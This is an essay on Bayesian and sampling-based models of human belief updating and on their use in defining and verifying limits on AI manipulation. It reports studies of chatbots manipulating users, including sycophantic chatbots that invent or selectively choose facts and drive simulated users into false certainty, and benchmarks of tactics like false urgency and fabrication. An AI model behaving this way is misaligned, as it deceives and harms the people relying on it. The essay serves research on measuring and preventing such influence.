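# Resource-rational and sampling-based models of belief updating, and their use in defining limits on manipulation

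## Why a limit on manipulation needs a model of the person

Belief updating is the change in how probable a person thinks something is after new information or further thought. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is the standard for doing this correctly, and decades of psychology experiments show that people depart from it in regular ways. For example, they often change their beliefs too little in response to good evidence. Resource-rational and sampling-based models, a family of theories in cognitive science, trace many of these departures to one cause: people roughly follow Bayes' rule, but they have little time, thinking takes effort, and they draw on only a few remembered or imagined cases.

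Most of this literature doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it bears on AI because chatbots change what people believe by amounts that researchers can now measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which 1,242 people answered trivia questions. Their beliefs about the right answer moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, and by 9 after they talked to another person. To limit that kind of influence and prove that a system stays within the limit, we need a human model, which is a formal description that predicts what a person will believe or do after receiving a given message. The theories from cognitive science are one candidate, and there are two older alternatives.

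### Bayes' rule in numbers

Take a buyer who is looking at a used car and wonders whether the gearbox is faulty. From what she knows of cars that age, she puts the probability at 20%. That is her prior. A mechanic runs a test that comes out positive for 90% of faulty gearboxes and for 30% of sound ones. Those two figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The test comes out positive, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability she should assign now:

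P(faulty | positive) = P(positive | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(positive)

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways of getting a positive result, from a faulty gearbox and from a sound one. The calculation is shorter in odds. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the gearbox is faulty. A positive result is three times as likely if the gearbox is faulty (0.9 against 0.3), and the evidence affects her belief only through this ratio. Multiplying her starting odds by three gives 3 to 4, which is 43% again.

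Suppose a rival dealer's chatbot then writes to her, "Imagine the gearbox failing on the motorway with your children in the back." The chatbot would send the same line about any car, sound or faulty, so the ratio is one and her belief should stay at 43%. If it rises to 50% anyway, this is influence without evidence, meaning a change in belief caused by a message that carries no information about the matter in question.

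### Rules about effects

An effect-based specification is a rule for an AI system based on how its messages affect a person's beliefs or choices, rather than on their wording or the system's intent. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take a similar view of people's preferences in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that alignment is less about controlling what an AI system does than about regulating its influence on how those preferences change over time.

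A made-up rule for the car buyer shows why such a specification needs a human model. Let B(x, m) be the belief of a person with background x after message m, and let r be the reference belief against which the rule measures the message's effect. The rule requires B(x, m) to be within five percentage points of r. If r is 43%, the motorway message breaks the rule when B(x, m) is 50% and satisfies it when B(x, m) is 43%. The words are identical in both cases, so checking the rule requires knowing the function B, which is the human model, as well as reading the message.

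Work on AI systems already contains functions of this kind, though some are less explicit than others. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a "belief function" that maps what a person observes to a probability distribution over what the AI may have done. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) relies on a human model less openly. It defines a score called belief misalignment, which is the change in the distance between a listener's beliefs and the truth from before the conversation to after it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. This is an effect-based measure, but the beliefs come from a language model standing in for the listener. If that model updates differently from a person, the score measures the effect on the model's beliefs rather than the person's.

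In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) divide a safety guarantee into three parts: a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that describes how the system's outputs change the world, and a verifier that proves the outputs meet the specification according to the model. Without a world model, they argue, one can verify only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what outcomes follow. They expect that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. As a fallback, they propose a model that allows a set of possible behaviours for each person, with the verifier checking the specification against every behaviour in the set.

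That difficulty makes rules about wording appealing. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, has judgment rules for fifteen strategies. One is false urgency, where the AI presses the user with phrases like "must act immediately". Another is fabrication, where the AI states a figure as fact although its private reasoning shows no solid source for it. A judge can apply both rules to a transcript without knowing anything about the user.

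Wording is a poor guide to effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with an AI assistant, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or scoring persuasion on the conversations, and found that the methods' output did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success. A rule about wording may still be worth having, since lying to people is bad even when it fails, but it doesn't limit what happens to their beliefs.

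### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A rule could mention things other than wording and effect. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted the existing definitions of manipulation along four axes and asked how each could be measured.

A system has an incentive, roughly, when influencing people would raise its reward in training. To find one, researchers draw a causal diagram of the system and its surroundings and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on its incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

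Another approach is to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent so that it is not rewarded for effects that pass through "delicate" states, such as a person's political beliefs. They acknowledge that the agent may still systematically affect those states as a side effect. Their method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to be bad, a property they call stability, and they describe proving it as an open challenge. For beliefs, stability is a claim about how people respond to messages, so the method still assumes a model of the person, even though it seemed not to need one.

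Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They found no agreed way to measure this. But a definition without intent also covers accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once while exploring. The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) is this broad because it doesn't require intent. It requires only that the system benefits from the person's response and that its output, for example, bypassed the person's rational deliberation or left them in a faulty mental state.

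Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether they were aware, but they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear whether covertness should depend on ignorance of the training process, of the tactic, or of the fact that any system is operating. Since awareness depends on what a person believes, a rule about covertness also needs a model of the person.

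Harm is the axis closest to an effect-based specification, and Carroll and colleagues find the hardest problem there. Harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, so someone has to choose a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the person's earlier state, a news service that informs its readers counts as having harmed them. If it is how the person would have changed without the system, someone must decide what "without" means (a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all) and whether that change would have been good.

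In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that there was no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation by an AI system, even for people with full access to it. That assessment has dated quickly, as researchers have since run large controlled experiments on belief change. In one with 76,977 participants, listed by Bengio and colleagues, AI systems shifted views on policy issues by 12 percentage points. The vocabulary of incentives, intent and covertness has dated less. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applied it to legal drafting, but warned against tying manipulation too tightly to covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective, but measures its effect as belief shift. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

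Even with better experiments, a limit on manipulation would still need a model of the person. An experiment measures the average effect of conversations that have already happened. The limit has to apply to a message the system has not yet sent, to a person who was not in any experiment, so it requires a prediction of how the message will affect that person.

### Three candidate models

An ideal observer applies Bayes' rule exactly, with unlimited computation. Economists and computer scientists use this model to prove theorems. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who tries to guess a string of bits and an AI that knows the string but wants the user to guess "1" as often as possible. They prove that when the AI pursues its own aim optimally, the user does at most one and a half times as well as by relying on the prior alone. The proof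 treats the user as an ideal observer. A buyer who reasons this way, and knows that the chatbot sends the motorway message about every car, stays at 43% after receiving it.

A catalogue of heuristics lists shortcuts and biases separately, with no shared mechanism. A typical entry is framing, in which people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. Another might be that people judge vivid events to be more probable. That entry would apply to the motorway message, and we could use it to predict a rise in judged probability, with the size estimated from past experiments on vividness.

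The approximate-Bayesian reasoner aims at the answer that Bayes' rule gives but has to get there cheaply, for example by drawing a few mental samples, each a remembered or imagined case, and counting. Suppose the buyer calls to mind seven cars like this one, and three of them have bad gearboxes. Her estimate is 3 in 7, or 43%. The chatbot's message then puts one more breakdown in her head. If she counts it along with the rest, she is at 4 in 8, and her estimate has risen to 50% with no new evidence. (The numbers are invented. Actual models differ over how people draw the samples and what they do with the count.)

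### Four tests

If a limit on manipulation is defined using a model of the person, that model has to predict what people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to report their belief after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their belief. The rest shifted considerably early on and then partly reverted, a pattern that a before-and-after survey would miss. The researchers also built a simulated person around a network of linked beliefs, which each argument nudges up or down depending on its relevance and rhetorical style. A language model acting as judge rated the simulation's conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100), and rated those of an ordinary chatbot playing the same part at about 65. Seeming human to a judge is easier than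 predicting a particular person's beliefs, but the choice of model also changed how effective a persuader appeared. A deliberately naive persuader seemed mildly effective against the ordinary chatbot and slightly counterproductive against the network. Prediction remains hard, and the predictions of the language models that Shen and colleagues tested correlated with people's actual belief shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5.

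A human model that is accurate on average isn't enough if it doesn't predict the kind of influence the limit is meant to stop. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing about them may barely change the odds you should give to a crash. If the model predicts that messages like this don't change beliefs, they will all pass, and the verifier will certify a system that sends nothing else. So we also need to check whether the model predicts a change in belief when a message carries no evidence.

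The limit also needs a reference belief that people could accept as the right point of comparison. This is a form of the baseline problem from the discussion of harm. A model of the person may supply that belief, such as the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, or it may only predict what the person will come to believe, without specifying what they should have believed.

Finally, a guarantee requires estimating the model's parameters accurately enough for real people, which may be difficult. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs while an AI system watches. They prove that a user with a certain simple, fixed bias produces exactly the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user in a suitably altered environment, so no method based on watching choices can tell the two apart better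 than chance. When the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does, the system can detect it, but only by deliberately intervening and observing the response. The system would then be influencing the user in order to learn how much influence is allowed.

Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a model of a person has a 1% chance of being wrong on each message, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a hundred messages.

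## The ideal Bayesian observer as a model of the person

A limit on manipulation can use an ideal observer to predict what a person will believe after a message, or to set a standard for what she should believe. If the car buyer's belief rises to 50% after the motorway message, the ideal observer's 43% was a wrong prediction, but it is still a good standard.

The model predicts people's behavior with mixed success. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle persuasive advice, reviews research on people and reports that an optimal Bayesian model best captures how people allow for an adviser's motives. It also mentions that listeners don't guard against speakers who anticipate which unstated meanings they will infer. People also depart from Bayes' rule in many systematic ways. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) mentions under-reaction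 and over-reaction to news, confirmation bias and neglect of the prior, among others.

### What exact updating implies

Before the mechanic tests the gearbox, the buyer can work out where she may end up. There is a 42% chance of a positive result, which would take her from 20% to 43%, and a 58% chance of a negative one, which would take her down to about 3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 20%, exactly where she started. The same holds for any evidence. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and sum over all the messages m that she might receive:

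Σ P(m) × P(h | m) = Σ P(h and m) = P(h)

An ideal observer never expects a message to move her belief in a particular direction, provided she knows how the sender chooses his messages. If the mechanic passes on only positive results and she doesn't know it, her P(m) is wrong and her belief will tend to rise. An onlooker who starts from a different belief can also expect hers to move in a particular direction, a case that *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines. For example, a seller who is sure that the gearbox is sound expects the test to lower her belief from 20% to about 15% on average, so he has a reason to pay for it.

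Presentation also doesn't affect exact updating. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, note that a signal has no meaning beyond the beliefs it induces. Whether the mechanic says "positive" or "fault indicated" makes no difference if he would use both phrases in the same circumstances. Order doesn't matter either, because the buyer multiplies her odds by one ratio after another. A result that triples her odds and a result that halves them turn 1 to 4 into 3 to 8 in either order. Naming particular faults, such as worn bearings or a leaking seal, changes nothing, since her 20% already covers them. People's judgments, however, do shift when someone names instances of an event or mentions a number first. Presentation matters to an exact updater only when the sender's choice of words, order or examples depends on what he knows. If the mechanic mentions worn bearings because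 he found metal in the oil, the mention is evidence.

This makes the ideal observer convenient for a verifier, who can ignore the tone, length and sequence of messages. The verifier needs to know only how often the system sends each message in each state of the world, and what the person believes about those frequencies.

### Leading a judge who makes no mistakes

A sender can still steer an ideal observer. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests and witnesses to use. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

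The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a conclusive one. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A finding of guilt therefore raises the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty to 30 in 60, or 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

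The judge's average belief is still 30%, because her belief is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four. But the prosecutor cares only about how often it reaches 50%. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

Dughmi and Xu point out that the prosecutor can't do this by asserting guilt every time, because the judge would then ignore what he says. He needs to conduct a real investigation and report it honestly. Neither a rule against false statements nor a cap on the average change in her belief would stop him.

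### A chatbot that agrees

Unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence, chatbot users often don't know how a chatbot selects what to tell them. One influence on that selection is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy alone could produce a delusional spiral, in which a long conversation leaves someone confident of something outlandish. They cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project.

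Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each fact favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe, and with probability 2/5 if they are dangerous.
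3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whichever statement will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just given, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. They did this for a naive user, who takes the chatbot to be impartial, and for an informed user, who knows the chatbot's strategy but not the value of π. They also tested a chatbot that can choose which facts to report but can't invent any.

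| User | Chatbot | How often the user becomes falsely certain |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Free to invent facts | More often than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | True statements only | Less often than with invented facts, but still above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Free to invent facts | Far less often; above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
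| Informed | True statements only | Less often than naive users; above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

For the naive user, each statement multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. She becomes 99% sure of the danger once she has heard twelve more statements for danger than for safety, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. With an impartial chatbot this happens to fewer than one user in a hundred, because three facts in five point to safety. A sycophantic chatbot favours neither view, but once a few chance statements have tipped her towards danger, she voices that opinion more often, and the chatbot tends to back her up each time. At π = 1 the facts no longer affect what she hears, and she is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of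 naive users became falsely certain at π = 0.8.

To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of falsehood, Chandra and colleagues added a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user thinks. It misled naive users less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above zero.

True statements can mislead her because the chatbot chooses which of two facts to tell her. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her with a true fact unless both facts favour safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So a fully sycophantic chatbot gives her a true fact that suggests danger in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

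If she knew the chatbot's policy, she could correct for it. A fact in favour of danger would then be weak evidence, because the chatbot presents one whenever it can. It would do so with probability 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.64 if they are safe, a ratio of only 1.3. A fact in favour of safety would mean that the chatbot had found nothing on her side, and would multiply the odds of safety by 2.25. But the informed user has to infer the policy from the conversation, which is easy when the chatbot invents facts and always agrees, and harder when its statements are true. In the easy case she soon disregards what it says, and her belief stays near 50%. Among informed users, the truthful chatbot misled more people than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them.

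Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive a related result algebraically. Their chatbot generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user states, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world. The average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change, but individual users grow increasingly certain, so anyone who monitored only the average would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

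In the same paper's experiment, 557 people tried, over three rounds with a chatbot, to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with GPT-5.1 without special instructions. That chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The model predicts this for an exact reasoner who mistakenly trusts the chatbot. But a slow or biased reasoner would probably fail in the same way, so we learn little from the experiment about which kind of reasoner people resemble.

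### Are people always easier to mislead?

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal Bayesian models a "theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". If even an exact reasoner spirals, we shouldn't be surprised when people do. The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, gives this argument some support. He suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

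However, a proof that a chatbot is safe for ideal observers doesn't guarantee that it is safe for people, because the ideal observer gives only an upper bound on people's robustness.

I think the bound also fails as stated, for a reason that begins with the word "ideal".

The naive user updates exactly but is wrong about the chatbot, and that mistake causes most of her trouble. Another user might start at 50% and be right about how the chatbot chooses its statements, including how likely each value of π is. To become 99% confident of danger, she must hear a set of statements that is at least 99 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. She can therefore reach that confidence at most one time in 99 when vaccines are safe, even if she always reaches it when they are dangerous. This is why informed users do so well in the simulations (Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2%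 became falsely certain at any π he tried). An accurate picture of the sender protects an exact reasoner from false certainty, but not from a prosecutor who needs only 50% confidence.

People can also do better than the naive user by updating more slowly. Suppose a user gives each statement half its proper weight, so two statements multiply her odds by 1.5. (Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this case.) To become 99% sure of danger, she needs 23 more statements for it than against it, while the naive user, who gives each statement its proper weight, needs twelve. With π = 0.5 and a chatbot free to invent facts, the standard formula for random walks gives the naive user a 31% chance of eventually becoming falsely certain and the slow user a 25% chance. A user who never changed her mind would avoid this risk but would also never learn anything.

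Stubbornness also helps the judge against the prosecutor. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a "conservative" reasoner, who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the correct posterior. If the judge moves halfway from her prior of 30%, a finding of guilt brings her to the 50% she needs to convict only if it would bring an exact reasoner to 70%. The prosecutor's best single investigation then produces a finding of guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and only about 13 innocent ones. The judge convicts about 43 people instead of 60 and gets about 87 verdicts right instead of 70, because her stubbornness forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence.

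A sender can raise a conservative reasoner's average belief by repeating himself. A conservative reasoner moves only part of the way to the belief that the evidence supports. For an exact reasoner, a series of messages has the same effect as one message that contains them all, but Azrieli and Das show that this fails for a conservative one. In their example, a person starts at 50% and moves halfway each time, and the sender wants her belief to be as high as possible. He begins by revealing whether the claim is true. If it is false, she falls to 25% and he stops. If it is true, she rises to 75%, he shows her the same proof again, and she rises to 87.5%. Her belief averages about 56%, compared with 50% for an exact reasoner, although he told her nothing false.

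*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) proves that exact Bayesian updating is not systematically better or worse for the persuader than any other rule in a broad class of updating rules.

Exact updating can do worse than conservative updating even when nobody is trying to persuade the reasoner. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and someone considers only two possibilities, 40% and 60%. An exact reasoner becomes certain of 60%. Bervoets and colleagues prove that a conservative reasoner, who reacts less and less to new evidence but still enough to keep learning, settles on a blend of the two that correctly predicts 55%. This counts against the ideal observer as a standard for how people should reason, as well as a prediction of how they do, since the true explanation is rarely among those people consider.

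The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A real user can ask a doctor, and may start with more than 50% confidence in vaccines, which Chandra and colleagues say lowers the rates of delusional spiraling throughout. Their simulations establish that a delusional spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but leave open whether every departure from exact reasoning makes a person easier to mislead.

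### Messages that carry no evidence

The ideal observer is useful in a limit on manipulation because it can account for selective truth. The prosecutor's report and the truthful chatbot's facts would both pass a fact-check, but the model still shows how they change what a person believes or does. To use the model, a verifier has to know what the person assumes about the sender, because the naive and the informed user respond very differently to the same words.

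Chatbots do more in real conversations than state facts. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of the chatbots' messages contained a summary that reflected the user's words back, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user. One told a user that their idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, however, every message is a claim about one of two facts. Praise might fit this model if the user considers the chatbot a good judge of ideas. A bare summary of what the user just said doesn't, because she already knew it. Like the motorway message, it leaves an ideal observer's belief unchanged, however often the chatbot repeats it.

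Better estimates of the prior or the likelihoods won't change that. The updating rules that de Clippel and Zhang study are less strict, and some let an uninformative message move a belief. But each rule takes the correct posterior and returns a distorted one. Two messages that carry no evidence lead to the same correct posterior, and so to the same distorted one. The motorway message would therefore move the buyer's belief as far as a remark about the weather would. To distinguish the two, a model has to describe the effects a message has on the buyer besides providing evidence, such as bringing particular breakdowns to mind.

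## Judging probability from a few mental samples

If people judge probability by counting mental samples, an event should seem more probable when examples of it come to mind easily. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, describe two classic results. People think a word is more likely to begin with K than to have K as its third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. People also expect four pages of a novel to contain more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than with N as the sixth letter, though all those "-ing" words have N as the sixth letter. Zhu and colleagues then ask how people turn their samples into a probability, a step earlier researchers had often taken for granted.

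### From cases to a number

The simplest method is to report the frequency, as the car buyer did when she estimated 43% from three bad gearboxes in seven cars. With very few samples, this gives extreme answers. A buyer who can recall only one similar car, with a sound gearbox, would conclude that such gearboxes never fail. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of getting within two percentage points of the true figure, which is far more than anyone can recall.

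In the Bayesian sampler model, a person adjusts an event's frequency in their mental samples using a rough expectation about probabilities in general. They judge the event's probability in four steps.

1. She draws N mental samples. The event happens in each one with probability P, which is her underlying belief. She can't look P up directly.
2. She counts the samples in which the event happens. Call the count S.
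3. She combines the count with a prior over probabilities, a symmetric Beta distribution written Beta(β, β). She uses the same prior whatever the question.
4. She reports the average of the resulting posterior, which is (S + β) / (N + 2β).

The formula adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. With β = 1, the buyer who recalls three bad gearboxes in seven cars reports 4 in 9, or 44%. If she recalls only one car, and its gearbox was sound, she reports 1 in 3 instead of zero.

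The prior describes how often probabilities of each size come up in life, and contains no information about gearboxes. At β = 1, all probabilities are equally common. Below 1, very high and very low probabilities are the most common. To estimate a realistic β, Zhu and colleagues combined data on how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" with the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best fit was β = 0.27.

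Hedging like this makes estimates more accurate on average. If all probabilities are equally common and someone draws five samples, the raw frequency has a root-mean-square error of 18 percentage points, compared with 15 for the formula with β = 1. But for an event with a probability of 5%, the error is 10 points for the frequency and 15 for the formula. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a person who knows what kind of event she is judging could do better with a prior suited to it.

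### The pull towards 50%

On average S equals N × P, so the average judgment is

N / (N + 2β) × P + β / (N + 2β)

With five samples and β = 1, the average estimate is (5/7)P + 1/7. An event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 18%, one with a probability of 95% gets 82%, and one with a probability of 50% gets 50%. This pull toward 50% weakens as the number of samples grows.

Psychologists have observed this pattern many times and call it conservatism. Some, including Azrieli and Das, also use the word for changing one's mind too little after new evidence, but here it describes a single estimate. Zhu and colleagues doubt that the pattern should be called a bias. Someone who has drawn five samples without a failure shouldn't rule failure out, and anyone who allows for that possibility will overestimate the probability of events that are in fact impossible.

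The drawback is that her judgments become inconsistent with one another. Suppose the buyer's underlying belief is that the gearbox has a 20% chance of being faulty, made up of four faults at 5% each. If a dealer asks about the gearbox as a whole, her answer averages 29%. If he asks about each fault separately, her answers average about 18% each, for a total of 71%. He could therefore sell her four separate warranties for far more than she would pay for one that covers everything. The warranty example is invented, but Zhu and colleagues warn that judgments like these leave a person open to exploitation.

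If she drew 100 samples for each question, the figures would be 21% for the whole and 24% for the four parts. People who draw more samples should therefore be both more accurate and more consistent. Most past studies had not found this link between accuracy and consistency, but *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) found it in a larger experiment on poker, both when comparing novices with experts and when comparing individuals.

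### Why a combination can seem likelier than its parts

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about a woman called Linda and consider it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

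Conservatism alone doesn't explain the fallacy. If someone draws the same number of samples for both questions, the formula pulls both averages towards 50% but keeps them in the same order. So Zhu and colleagues also assume that people may get through fewer samples in the same amount of time when they check each one for two things, because this takes more work than checking for one.

Suppose the buyer's underlying belief is 5% that the gearbox will fail this winter, and 4% that it will fail this winter on a motorway. She draws five samples for the single event and two for the combination. With β = 1, her average judgments are

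failure this winter: (5 × 0.05 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 0.18

failure this winter on a motorway: (2 × 0.04 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.27

With two samples, she reports 25% even when neither contains a motorway breakdown. If she answers each question once, she gives the motorway breakdown the higher probability about 79% of the time. With five samples for both questions, she would do so only about 15% of the time.

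The same arithmetic predicts when the fallacy should disappear. If she put the probability of a failure this winter at 50%, her average judgment would stay at 50%, well above 27%. Experimenters have found pairs of events for which the fallacy occurs less often than chance would produce. Those pairs are a problem for configural weighted averaging, a successful rival theory in which people judge a combination by averaging the probabilities of its parts. An average can't fall below the less likely part, so that theory never predicts a fallacy rate below chance.

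People commit the fallacy considerably more often when they choose which of two statements is more probable than when they put a number on each. This is hard for a sampling model to explain, because someone who is choosing could check both statements against the same samples and would then never commit the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people keep only a tally of their samples from one question to the next, and that they draw more samples when they have to produce a number. Their own experiments asked only for numbers, so they don't show whether this explanation is right.

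### Misread samples

Costello and Watts had already explained conservatism without a prior. In their theory, probability theory plus noise, which they set out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people do report the frequency but misread some of their samples. Each sample has a probability d of landing on the wrong side of the count. The chance that a sample counts as a failure is then

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

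If P is 5%, she has nineteen sound gearboxes in mind for every bad one, so she misreads many more sound ones as bad than bad ones as sound. At d = 1/7, the average judgment is 18%, the same as for the sampler with five samples and β = 1.

The two theories agree on average whenever

d = β / (N + 2β)

This holds for both single events and combinations, because Costello and Watts later assumed extra noise for combinations, which affects average judgments in the same way as the smaller samples Zhu and colleagues assume. Most of the evidence from average judgments therefore supports both theories equally, although Costello and Watts attribute the pull towards 50% to error and Zhu and colleagues attribute it to caution.

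Much of that evidence comes from sums that ought to equal zero. For any two kinds of weather, A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

If the noise is the same for every question, it adds d to each judgment. The sum with "or" has two plus signs and two minus signs, so the noise cancels and the sum of people's answers should average zero. The sum with "not" has one more plus sign than minus signs, so it should average more than zero.

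Costello and Watts found both patterns. They concluded that people follow probability theory, contrary to the heuristics tradition, and that random noise causes the errors. That conclusion is premature, since the Bayesian sampler produces the same sums without noise. But the result is still impressive, because the theory predicts that one sum will come out right and the other wrong, which a list of separate biases gives no reason to expect.

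### Same averages, different people

Average judgments aren't enough to estimate β and N separately, because they depend only on d, which depends only on the ratio of N to β. The three people in this table all have d = 1/7.

| Samples (N) | Prior (β) | Average judgment of a 5% event | Answer when no failure comes to mind | Answer after one planted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 18% | 14% | 50% |
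| 5 | 1 | 18% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 18% | 14% | 20% |

The last column shows the result if a message plants one imagined failure and the person counts it along with her own samples. Zhu and colleagues do not make this assumption, and the column only illustrates what a limit on manipulation would have to account for. A survey of average judgments could not distinguish these people, yet the same message shifts one person's judgment by 36 percentage points and another's by 6.

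Asking each person repeatedly can distinguish the one who draws one sample from the one who draws ten. For an event with a probability of 50%, the first always answers either 14% or 86%, while the second answers between 43% and 57% about two times in three.

### Weather questions

The theories disagree about how people judge conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy if it is frosty. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines frosty days and checks them for ice, so the usual formula applies. In Costello and Watts's theory, she goes through days of all kinds, picks out those that seem frosty, and works out what share of them seem icy, so she can misread both whether a day is frosty and whether it is icy.

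The gap can be large. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the probability that a frosty day is icy is 80%. With d = 0.1, the sampler's average answer is 74%. Someone who misreads some days might, out of a hundred, recognise nine of the ten frosty days but also mistake nine of the other ninety for frosty ones. Half of the days she counts as frosty are not, and her answer falls to about 43%.

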